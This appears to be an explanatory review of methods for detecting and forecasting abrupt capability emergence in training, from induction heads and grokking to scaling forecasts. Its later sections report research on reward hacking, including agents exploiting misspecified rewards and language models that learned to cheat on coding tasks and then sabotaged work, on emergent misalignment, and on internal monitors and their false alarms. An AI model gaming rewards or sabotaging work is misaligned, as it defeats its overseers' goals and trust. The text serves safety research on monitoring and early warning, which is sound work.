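
Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of examples with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. The researchers assigned the labels partly by hand. The result is also weaker evidence if random groups of words would often fit such simple descriptions, since common word types will dominate many groups anyway.

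POLCA gives more information about what a model is learning than the LLC does, because it returns a list of examples that a person can read. But it can't be used to give a warning in its present form, because step 1 uses the whole run to decide which directions to keep, and the grouping also relies on complete curves. It also takes a lot of computation and storage. In the addition experiment, the researchers needed the slopes for each of 5,000 output tokens every 20 steps for 10,000 steps, or at about 500 points in training. Each direction contains as many numbers as the model has weights, so 50 directions for a model with a billion parameters take 50 billion numbers to store. Kangaslahti and colleagues say the main obstacles to using larger models are the steep directions and the frequent checkpoints, though their tests suggest that directions that are easier to compute would work nearly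 as well.

### Losses that begin to move together

*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, a preprint by Hennick and Corlouer, proposes a signal that researchers could compute during training. They record the loss on each of a fixed set of test examples, called probes, at regular intervals. They then compute a covariance matrix over a sliding window of recent measurements, which shows how strongly the losses vary together. The matrix's eigenvalues give the size of each independent pattern of variation. The main signal, the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of these eigenvalues. A second quantity, the participation ratio, estimates how many patterns matter.

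If the losses on four probes each have a variance of 1 and vary independently, the eigenvalues are all 1, so their variance is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If the four losses rise and fall in step, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so their variance is 3 and the participation ratio is 1. Hennick and Corlouer expect a new ability to make losses move together because it affects many examples at once. This can begin while the ability is still too weak to lower the loss noticeably.

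They also offer a proof for second-order transitions. In these, the valley that holds the network in its current state gradually flattens before the change, so the network takes longer to recover from small disturbances and its fluctuations grow. In a first-order transition, the network jumps from one valley to another, and neither has to flatten beforehand. *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a post by one of the preprint's authors, accepts that this theory offers no early warning of first-order transitions, and says that both types occur in neural networks. But it also reports a signal in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, before changes it classes as first-order.

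Grokking may be another case the theorem doesn't cover. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* cites a theoretical study by Rubin and colleagues that treats grokking as a first-order transition. If that is right, the theorem can't explain why Hennick and Corlouer's signal also worked for grokking. The coordination between losses might still explain it, but wouldn't guarantee that the signal comes early.

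Besides deep linear networks and grokking, the researchers tested induction-head formation and emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in other situations. According to the post, the signal worked reliably in essentially all of these settings without tuning. In each case the researchers already knew when the transition happened and checked when the signal rose relative to it. These tests are evidence that the signal can rise before a transition, but they provide little information about how often it would rise when no new ability follows.

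The signal seems likely to give false alarms. A reader of the post asked whether it would also appear when a model learns a skill gradually. It could, because losses that fall steadily together over the window also vary together. Subtracting each loss's recent trend before computing the covariance would help separate gradual learning from sudden changes.

The method takes much less compute than the others because it needs only the losses on the probes, with no gradients and no separate search through the weights. Compute alone therefore wouldn't prevent its use on models with billions of parameters. The harder problem is choosing the probes. If none of them depends on the new ability, their losses can't reveal it, and the post acknowledges that a small random sample won't be enough for large models. Researchers don't need to know the circuit, but they need some idea of which tasks would show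 a new ability. When the signal rises, they can use the largest pattern of variation to identify the probes that moved together, which gives a clue to what the model is learning.

### Whether training divides into stages

These methods all assume that training contains distinct changes to find, and some evidence for that doesn't depend on the methods themselves. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Chang and colleagues that tracked the loss on a million unseen tokens in each of five pretraining runs. The loss on individual tokens sometimes rose or fell suddenly at consistent points across the runs, which would be unlikely if the changes were random noise.

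The stages in the LLC curve are weaker evidence. Any curve that rises and falls has flat points, and how many of them count depends on the smoothing and the chosen threshold. The stages also aren't necessarily short. Hoogland and colleagues located the flat points on a logarithmic time axis, and the stage in which induction heads formed lasted 8,500 steps, as long as all the earlier training. They don't claim that other models will develop the same way, and they expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

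Mechanisms inside a model can also develop gradually, as function-vector heads do in Pythia. Barez and colleagues point out that in the small network Singh and colleagues studied, many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp change. Fast and gradual change can both occur when a model learns a single fact. According to research that Kendiukhov reviews, a model trained further on new facts quickly forms a rough circuit for them and then refines it slowly.

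Small models may have clear stages mainly because they have few things to learn. If a large model learns thousands of skills at overlapping times, a measure of the whole model will average over them, just as the loss does. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as when in-context learning appears, to separate the LLC curve into stages. To find smaller changes, researchers would have to examine single heads or groups of examples, which takes more work and requires deciding in advance where to look.

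The function-vector heads could be used to test a detector of sudden changes. In Pythia's training runs, whose checkpoints are public, the detector should respond when the induction heads form early on, but not while the function-vector heads slowly strengthen. If it responds to both, it is detecting learning in general, which happens throughout training.

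## Forecasting when a capability will appear

With a detector, researchers learn that a network is changing, often when the change is already under way. With a forecast, they should learn in advance which ability will appear and when. They can check a forecast against the outcome only if it specifies five things:

1. The event: a test and a threshold that decide when the ability counts as present.
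2. The time at which the event should happen.
3. An interval around that time, with the probability that the event will fall inside it.
4. The lead time, which is the amount of training between the warning and the event.
5. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without the ability in which the same rule gives a warning anyway.

A warning rule's lead time means little unless we also know its false-alarm rate. A rule that gives a warning at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time, but its warnings are uninformative. Delaying the warning until the ability has almost arrived makes false alarms rare but leaves no time to act. To measure false alarms, researchers also need runs in which the ability never appears, which are rare in ordinary training.

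### Timing from the training configuration

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider forecast when induction heads will form before training has started. They need only two settings: the batch size B, which is the number of texts the model processes for each update of its weights, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each text. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The event was the point at which the attention score of the best induction head began its steep rise. Across the 35 models in which heads formed, the number of updates before this point was approximately

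U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before induction heads form by 23 percent. But each update then covers twice as many tokens, so the model processes 55 percent more text. Doubling the context size cuts the updates by 35 percent and raises the number of tokens by 30 percent. Model size made no significant difference.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the equation to 28 models and predicted the other seven, rotating which seven they left out. The equation explained 77 to 93 percent of the variation in the number of updates. They also trained six configurations with three seeds each, and the results typically differed by 2 to 16 percent across seeds.

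Despite a high correlation across such a wide range of settings, the equation's predictions can still have sizeable errors. For Pythia, with batches of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, the equation predicts that induction heads will appear after roughly 400 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. In later measurements, Pythia's best induction score was still only 0.02 at 1.07 billion tokens.

The effect of context size seems to contradict Zucchet and colleagues, who found that longer texts delay the change. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer context makes the right token harder to find but also gives the model more tokens and more repetition per update. In their experiments, the extra tokens and repetition outweighed the difficulty. They saw signs of a reversal at the largest contexts, so the equation may not hold there.

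The researchers also studied two statistics of the training text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same text, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. These statistics predicted whether induction heads would form, and reliability mattered more. The heads never formed at a reliability of 0.1, however frequent the repetition, but at a frequency of 0.1 they formed once reliability reached 0.3. The amount of repetition had no significant effect on when the heads formed, but the researchers compared too few settings to rule out a moderate effect.

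The equation gives a forecast before training begins, but the forecast is the same for every random seed. The researchers could fit the equation only because they had already observed the same event in dozens of models.

### Timing from the first half of the circuit

To forecast a single run, researchers have to measure something inside it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) measures the previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit. The work is a single-author preprint, and the models are small because Howe used one consumer graphics card. Howe recorded most predictions in a public code repository before running the tests, though no outside body registered them.

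Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. They learned an artificial language in which the next token depended on the current one and some passages repeated at varying distances. The event was the point at which a model's advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. The alarm sounded when a first-layer head placed at least 10 percent of its attention on the previous token. Howe compared this with the training loss, using the loss threshold that worked best in hindsight:

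| Signal | Rank correlation with the time of the event | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

Both signals put the runs in almost the same order, but the loss fell below its threshold only when the change had practically begun, and in one case 25 steps after the event. A correlation alone therefore can't show that a signal is useful for forecasting. Weak early signs of copying in the models' predictions didn't help predict the timing either (correlation −0.03).

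Howe used the rule's errors on 15 of the seeds to set a forecast interval that should cover 90 percent of new cases. The interval ran from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the event fell within it for all of the other 15 seeds.

The alarm adds more precision than early notice. All 30 events happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and someone who had seen a few earlier runs could have predicted roughly that range before training started. The alarm narrows the range from 1,750 steps to 300, but only after about 85 percent of the steps before the event have passed.

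To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not acquire the ability. Ten learned the same language without any repeated passages, and five had only one layer. The alarm sounded in none of them. Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new configurations:

| What changed | Events inside the forecast interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model and less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
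| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

These results are the best evidence so far for the precursor claim. In every run here, one part of the circuit was measurable well before the behaviour appeared, whereas in the small network of Singh and colleagues, the parts seemed to jump at almost the same time.

### A language that triggers false alarms

The previous-token head was a reliable sign in these models because it had no other use. In the original language, the current token is enough to predict the next one, except where a passage repeats. Howe therefore designed a second language in which the next token also depends on the previous one, so that a previous-token head lowers the loss even without repetition.

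In this language, the simple rule gave false alarms in all ten models that Howe trained without the ability to learn induction, between steps 650 and 4,400. A combined rule, which Howe had fixed beforehand, also required weak copying in the model's predictions at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in those models. In ten models that did learn induction, its alarms came in the same order as the events, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Weak copying alone misfired in two of those ten.

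A previous-token head is useful without induction in natural language too, so the simple rule would probably fail on ordinary text. The combined rule is more reliable, but it works partly by detecting an early form of the behaviour itself. Researchers could not build such a rule for an ability that has no weak form a test can detect.

Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across all the experiments when the right rule was used for each language. Even if these runs were a fair sample of all possible failures, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 percent. For the second language alone, which had ten runs, it could be as high as about 26 percent.

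### How much time the alarm leaves

The alarm's lead of 975 steps before the event was specific to the original training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, the lead became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 84.3 percent and a range of 74 to 90 percent across 80 runs.

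If t is the step at which the ability appears, the lead is

t − 0.843t = 0.157t

so about 16 percent of the wait remains. An observer doesn't know t, only the time of the alarm, and 0.157/0.843 is 0.19. The remaining wait is therefore about 19 percent of the training already done. If the alarm sounds at step 10,000, the ability should appear at about step 11,900.

Howe's interval for this rule extends from 1.11 to 1.36 times the time of the alarm, or from step 11,100 to step 13,600 in the example. This rule is much less precise than the fixed rule, but it requires no earlier runs with the same learning rate. For an alarm at step 5,500, the interval is about 1,400 steps wide, nearly as much as the whole spread among the 30 seeds.

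In a blind test at a new learning rate, all five events fell inside the interval. This test was easy to pass because the interval was wide enough to have covered all 80 earlier runs. The five ratios were all between 1.16 and 1.23, which is more informative.

Howe considers the constant ratio unexplained and suggests that other things the model could learn compete for the gradient. A rescaling of training time may account for part of the constancy. In the earlier example of a product of two weights, halving the learning rate doubles the time to every milestone, so the ratio between any two milestones stays the same. The 84 percent figure also depends on Howe's thresholds, because a lower threshold for the previous-token head would trigger the alarm earlier and probably cause more false alarms.

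No one has measured this ratio for another ability. If the ratio were the same, an ability that appeared after 100 days of training would set off the alarm on about day 84.

### Public checkpoints

Howe also looked for the same order of events in models that other organisations had trained. In five sets of Pythia checkpoints, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 by 1.07 billion tokens, while the induction score was 0.02 and copying gave almost no advantage. By the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93 and the advantage from copying was 9.7 nats.

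Two generations of OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, showed the same order. At 8 billion tokens, the first had a previous-token score of 0.43 and a copying advantage of 0.71 nats, still below the threshold of 2. At 1 billion tokens, the second had a previous-token score of 0.22 and no sign of copying. The next checkpoint Howe reports for it is at 21 billion tokens, so the rise in the previous-token score could have preceded copying by anything up to 20 billion tokens.

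These results show that the order also occurs outside Howe's artificial languages, but they don't test the forecast. The five Pythia sets share the same batch and context sizes, and all made the jump between the same two checkpoints, as Aoyama and colleagues' equation implies. Every model acquired the ability, so the results can't show whether the forecast would give false alarms. The first OLMo result raises doubts about applying the equation more widely. Aoyama and colleagues thought that OLMo's induction heads had probably formed before its first public checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, but the model Howe tested was still copying poorly at 8 billion.

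An ability can also fade after it appears. In the smallest Pythia model, the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens of training, so a correct forecast of when an ability will appear doesn't guarantee that the finished model will have it.

### Configuration or chance

Baherwani and colleagues found large differences between seeds in Pythia, which is surprising if the configuration determines the timing to within about 16 percent. Larger models also learned sooner in their experiments, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of size.

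The two groups measured different events. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the best head in the model began to show induction on random tokens. Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the model's most likely next token was correct on one particular prompt. That requires the correct token to have a higher probability than every other token in the vocabulary, including tokens that are likely for unrelated reasons. One induction head may be too weak to raise the correct token's probability that far, and other heads may have to form first.

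Aoyama and colleagues' own data show how much the criterion matters. With a batch size of 512, the model seemed to have failed to learn the task, judging by its accuracy on repeated tokens. But the average rank of the right token among all possible tokens improved abruptly. Accuracy did not reflect this improvement because it counts a prediction as correct only when the right token ranks first.

The two findings also concern different stages of training. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when induction heads form, so any variation among seeds within that gap is invisible. The large differences that Baherwani and colleagues observed arose later, over many thousands of steps, when the models probably already had some induction heads.

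Both findings can therefore be true. Batch and context size largely determine when the first induction heads begin to form, while chance has much more influence on when a model gets a given prompt right. Researchers could test this by applying both criteria to the same seeds, with closely spaced checkpoints. If the explanation is correct, forecasts will be least reliable for the events people usually care about, such as a model succeeding at a specific task.

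### Forecasts of grokking

Grokking should be easier to forecast, because the circuit can form thousands of steps before accuracy on unseen examples rises. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) linked grokking to oscillations in the loss early in training. Their method predicts whether a network will grok, but not when. They also note that a high learning rate can increase oscillations without directly leading to grokking, so researchers need to interpret the oscillations carefully when comparing runs with different settings.

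Howe tested forecasts of timing on 466 runs, including image classifiers with enlarged initial weights and transformers learning modular arithmetic. For image classifiers with held-out seeds, a forecast that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60 percent of the delay before generalisation.

The combined forecast failed in runs where Howe changed the training recipe to control the size of the weights or push the network towards certain internal features. A forecast based on the size of the weights also failed, with a median lead of zero. Some of the combined forecast's measurements had kept false alarms low by reflecting the usual conditions of training, which the interventions changed. A simpler measure of what the network's internal features contained still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms in runs that resembled successful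 ones.

Howe addressed this by requiring both that this measure be high and that the size of the weights be in a range where earlier experiments had shown generalisation to be possible. This rule gave a median lead of 12,400 steps under the changed recipes and missed no events. Fitted thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and images in either direction. In the arithmetic runs, no rule kept false alarms at or below 5 percent, because some networks that never generalised showed more signs of progress than successful ones did before their jump.

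One measure that didn't require knowing the right answers at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In new runs it raised false alarms, and Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the intervention. Hennick and Corlouer's spectral signal hasn't failed in this way, but nobody has tested it in a comparable way.

Two other studies from 2026 show why these standards matter. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks a geometric measure called the commutator defect in networks learning SCAN, a task of translating commands into sequences of actions. In 11 of 13 runs, the measure rose before the network grokked. The lead grew from 53 percent of the time to grokking at the highest learning rate to 97 percent at the lowest, which differs sharply from Howe's constant fraction. The fitted formula is

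lead = 0.149 · t^1.18

where t is the number of steps before grokking. This can't be a general law. Above about 40,000 steps, it gives a lead longer than t, so the warning would have to come before training began. The warnings also came at about step 800 in the fastest runs and step 3,000 in the slowest, while grokking itself came at about steps 1,700 and 115,000. Without knowing the learning rate, an observer could hardly infer the date from the alarm. Only one run failed to grok, which is too few to measure false alarms.

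*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports lead time and false alarms together, on new seeds. It finds that, as expected, a lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The test includes only five runs that grokked and 12 that did not, so a single false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by about 8 percentage points. The paper also dates grokking to the step at which test accuracy reaches 99 percent, so the lead time includes the period when accuracy is already rising.

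### Forecasts across model sizes

Before training a larger model, developers also want to know what it will be able to do. Precursors within a single run don't help with this, so researchers have extrapolated from smaller models, using either finer measurements or additional training.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured success rates too low for an ordinary test to show. Their method, PassUntil, has the model answer a question again and again until it has passed a set number of times, usually one or two. If it needs K attempts for r passes, the estimated success rate is r/K. With up to 100,000 attempts per question, this can reveal an ability that a model shows once in tens of thousands of tries. The researchers then assume that the success rate P depends on the number of parameters N as

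P = exp(−cN^−α)

which has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact match. They fitted the constants c and α to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of one with 2.4 billion. Their more detailed method fits a separate curve to each question:

| Task | Actual success rate | Predicted success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first model series | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
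| Writing code, second series | 4.279% | 4.402% | 3% |
| Understanding dates | 0.346% | 0.352% | 2% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The researchers emphasise an error of 0.05 percent, which is the smallest of the four. The largest error was on the film task, which is usually cited as an emergent ability. The predicted model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used for fitting. The method doesn't yet work for multiple-choice tests, where correct guesses hide small improvements.

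On five of eight tasks that require learning an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, success grew faster with model size than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues show mathematically that needing several reasoning steps would have the opposite effect, because the hardest step eventually holds back the rest. They suggest that a model contains several circuits for the same task and that the best one determines the result. A circuit that starts out weak but improves quickly with size would then have no visible effect in small models but determine the result in large ones. A formula with two circuits fitted the data better, as expected given its extra adjustable constants. The researchers did not use it to predict anything and call their test of the hypothesis superficial. If they are right, extrapolating from small models can fail without any sign in the data.

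Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, start from models that still perform at chance. They finetune these models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Finetuned models leave chance level at a higher pretraining loss, so a weaker model is enough, and more examples move the point further. The researchers describe accuracy as

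accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the level of guessing, A is the rate of improvement and E is the loss at which improvement begins. They measure how E changes with the number of finetuning examples and extrapolate to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

Researchers used only checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would begin to improve on four benchmarks. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true loss. Successful predictions took about a quarter of the computation needed to reach the ability on MMLU and school mathematics, and about half on tests of common sense and grammar.

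An error of 0.1 nats can still mean a large difference in model size. For a difficult programming test, the researchers forecast that Llama 2 would begin to improve at a loss 0.15 nats below that of its 70-billion-parameter version, which they estimate would take about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in size. Checking this forecast would require training a larger model on the same data.

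Later related methods look for correlations instead. Berti and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues, who used simpler tasks at small scale as proxies for abilities that appear later. Zhang and colleagues found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI reported predicting GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but only for abilities that the smaller models already had to some degree. When smaller models still perform at chance, Snell and colleagues' own method can make predictions for models trained with up to about four times as much computation.

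Snell and colleagues don't know why finetuning works. It may speed up the formation of a circuit, or it may bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't use when prompted. Patching could help distinguish these explanations. If patching the finetuned model's attention patterns into the original model produced the ability, the original would already contain most of what the task requires.

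## What early warning of dangerous capabilities would need

Howe forecast a harmless ability in models small enough to train dozens of times. Developers would like a similar warning for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. The parts of such an ability may develop inside a model while its behaviour still looks harmless, as the circuit for modular addition did for thousands of epochs. If so, behavioural tests would show nothing until the ability arrived, but monitoring the parts could give developers time to prepare.

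That argument depends on five conditions:

1. The capability rests on an identifiable circuit.
2. At least one component of the circuit forms before the capability appears.
3. Researchers know beforehand which component to watch.
4. The lead is long enough to act on.
5. False alarms are rare.

### Autonomous hacking as a test case

To break into a network, a model has to read code and configuration files, recognise a weakness, write a program that exploits it, and keep track of what it has found over many steps. Nobody has publicly traced this ability to a circuit. It probably draws on many mechanisms that also serve ordinary programming, and it depends partly on tools and software outside the weights that connect the model to a network. A narrower skill, such as recognising one type of programming error, is more likely to be traceable to a circuit.

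Some components of hacking certainly form early, but detecting them may not give useful warning. A model learns to read code long before it can attack a network, but so do models that never become capable attackers. An alarm based on reading code would be as unreliable as one based on the previous-token head was in Howe's second language. In addition, the last thing a model acquires before it can hack may be reliability over many steps, which need not involve any new component.

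Researchers can identify which component to watch for only by studying a model that already has the ability. They could then monitor later models for that component, but they would have no warning before the first model acquired the ability. This limitation is serious because developers are least prepared for that first model.

The lead time needed depends on the response. If Howe's ratio held for hacking, which nobody has tested, an alarm on day 50 of training would give nine or ten days' warning. That is enough time to run more tests or restrict access to the weights, but probably not to develop a new safeguard.

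False alarms become more likely when developers watch for several abilities. With 20 monitors that each have an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a training run, 64 percent of runs would have at least one false alarm. Even with a single good monitor, about half the alarms can be false if the ability is rare. Suppose the ability appears in one run out of ten, and the monitor detects it 90 percent of the time but gives a false alarm in 9 percent of the other runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 90 alarms would be correct and 81 would be false. That error rate may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a day of extra tests, but not if it stops a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

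Measuring the false-alarm rate for hacking would also be hard. Howe could block induction by removing repetition from the training data, but nobody knows how to train a model that is excellent at programming and can't learn to hack. Developers can't afford dozens of large training runs to find out.

### Reward hacking

Olsson and colleagues chose reward hacking as their example of a harmful behaviour that might begin abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied it with reinforcement learning in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, a video game and insulin treatment. They trained agents on nine rewards that differed somewhat from the true goal. In five cases, more capable agents did worse on the true goal, and in four of those five the decline was sudden.

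In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that were joining a motorway. The true goal was short journey times, but the reward was for high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck on the slip road.

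These changes occurred between agents of different sizes, not during one agent's training, and Pan and colleagues did not look for an internal change. They tested whether behaviour could reveal the problem by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Every detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks. They concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough and called for interpretability methods that could identify new behaviours early.

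Language models can also learn reward hacking. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic used synthetic documents to teach models how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained them in its own production coding environments. The models learned to cheat, and they also became misaligned in ways that were not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging work. The study links cheating to these other behaviours but does not establish an internal change that came first. The cheating itself could serve as a warning, and developers can look for it in a model's outputs.

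The warning would be unreliable, though. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the work with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models cheated consistently but became misaligned only sometimes.

Conditions outside the model may also predict when cheating begins. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes small language models that stopped cheating, solved tasks honestly for a while, and then went back to cheating. Two experiments linked the relapse to a shortage of reward for honest work. On easier tasks, one of two models never relapsed. Both models relapsed sooner when the researchers allowed fewer correct solutions to count towards each update. A developer could monitor how much reward comes from honest work without knowing anything about the model's circuits.

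### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best place to look for an internal warning of harmful behaviour, because researchers can produce it in a few hundred training steps. In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition during such training. They used a very small adapter, a set of extra weights that learns while the original weights stay fixed, and found that the direction in which it was changing turned abruptly around the transition. This internal change accompanied the misalignment but did not clearly precede it.

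Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the result in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. To detect turns, they compared the adapter's position v at step t with its positions five steps earlier and later:

turn = cosine similarity of (v₍t+5₎ − v₍t₎) and (v₍t−5₎ − v₍t₎)

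The value is −1 if the adapter keeps moving in a straight line and 1 if it reverses. It spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers, and no similar spike appeared in the later phases. The measure went up and down whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned. The comparison is loose, because Rao and colleagues compared changes of direction in a minimal adapter with misalignment rates in a larger one. Still, the measure isn't ready for use as a warning sign, because the signal disappeared in a close replication.

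The same experiment shows how easily a property of the data can mislead. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model and protect it against a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the protection disappeared.

Some early signs may be visible in a model's outputs. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Arnold and Lörch found in 2025 that a model's style and persona change first and its alignment degrades last, and that the loss of alignment makes up only about 3 percent of the total change in behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein also found a similar delay. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for most comparisons, and tested saved checkpoints with 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I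 trusted them, I would". Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds.

In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93 percent of the coding task by the last safe checkpoint. A developer who tested every checkpoint could therefore have stopped early and lost little of the coding ability. However, Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if it was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. A test of this size could have missed a small increase, so misalignment may have begun somewhat earlier.

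The most direct test of an internal monitor comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, give the model instructions that express or contradict a trait, such as honesty or power-seeking. The average difference between its internal vectors in the two cases gives a direction for that trait. Repeat this for seven traits.
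2. At each checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far its average internal vector has moved along each direction.
3. Use earlier training runs, with known rates of misaligned answers, to fit a formula that predicts the rate from the seven movements.
4. Raise an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6 percent.

Nghiem and colleagues applied the trait monitor to 36 new runs of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At 217 of the 468 checkpoints, more than 6 percent of answers were misaligned. The trait monitor missed only four of these checkpoints, while a monitor based on training loss missed 102. The trait monitor also distinguished harmful training from other training. When they trained Llama on safe answers to questions about extreme sports, its internal vectors moved 72 percent as far as they did with dangerous answers to the same questions, but the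 monitor predicted only 21 percent as much misalignment.

The monitor did much worse as an early warning. Of the 24 runs that became misaligned, four set off the alarm before the misaligned answers passed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterwards, so the median lead was zero. The internal change was real, but it usually appeared at the same time as the behaviour. None of the 12 runs that stayed below the threshold set off an alarm, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 22 percent.

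The monitor also needs calibration for each setting. It missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibration, and 16 percent of them after recalibration. It failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. Calibration requires examples of dangerous runs, which is another form of the third condition.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found an internal sign that, in one sense, appears earlier. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many separate features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is much stronger evidence that the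 feature influences behaviour than a correlation would be.

When the training data mixed good and bad advice, this feature was already active with 5 percent bad advice, whereas the behavioural tests showed misalignment only at 25 to 75 percent. These figures compare models trained on different data mixtures, not stages of a single run. A developer could therefore use the feature to reject a dataset after a trial run, but not to predict how many training steps remain before a model misbehaves. Wang and colleagues found the feature by comparing models before and after they became misaligned, so it could not have warned of the first case.

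### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

Induction heads form in pretraining, but developers often teach models to solve hard tasks afterwards, through reinforcement learning, where improvement can be just as abrupt. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, introduced DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems. In one family, the model must sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, using a programming language the researchers invented. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters failed every problem, even with 128 attempts at each.

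Rewarding only complete solutions did not help, because no attempt succeeded and there was nothing to reinforce. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed. After about 100 steps, they switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, the model solved less than 1 percent of the problems, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent.

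A simple calculation shows why this kind of reward can produce a plateau without any composition. Suppose a model has one adjustable number θ and succeeds with probability p = σ(θ), where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Gradient steps that maximise the expected reward change p at the rate

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

In reinforcement learning, p rises about 60,000 times faster at a success rate of one half than at one in a thousand, because the model has to find a solution before it can learn from it. If the model learns from written solutions, as in pretraining, the rate is p(1 − p)² and the ratio is only 125. Sun and colleagues used a method that compares 16 attempts at each problem. This changes the exact rates but not the basic difficulty, since at a success rate of one in a thousand, only about 1.6 percent of problems would have a successful attempt to learn from.

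Rising partial credit would have given early warning of the breakthrough, but it would also have caused a false alarm on a harder family of problems. There, partial credit rose and then levelled off, and the model never solved a single problem completely.

Training first on a related pattern-matching task led to near-complete mastery of the robot problems, while training first on an equally difficult task about numbers did not. The model may have reused a mechanism for finding patterns in sequences that it had already learned. Sun and colleagues report no internal measurements that would confirm this, so their results support the sharpness claim but leave the circuit claim untested.

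*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect hidden progress. In its simplified model of training on a mixture of short and long tasks, the reward on long tasks stays near zero for a long time and then rises rapidly. Meanwhile, training on shorter tasks keeps sharpening the internal features that long tasks need, even after the reward on the shorter tasks has stopped rising. Monitoring those features could in principle give a warning, but monitoring rare successes on long tasks might not, because most early successes in this analysis are lucky guesses.

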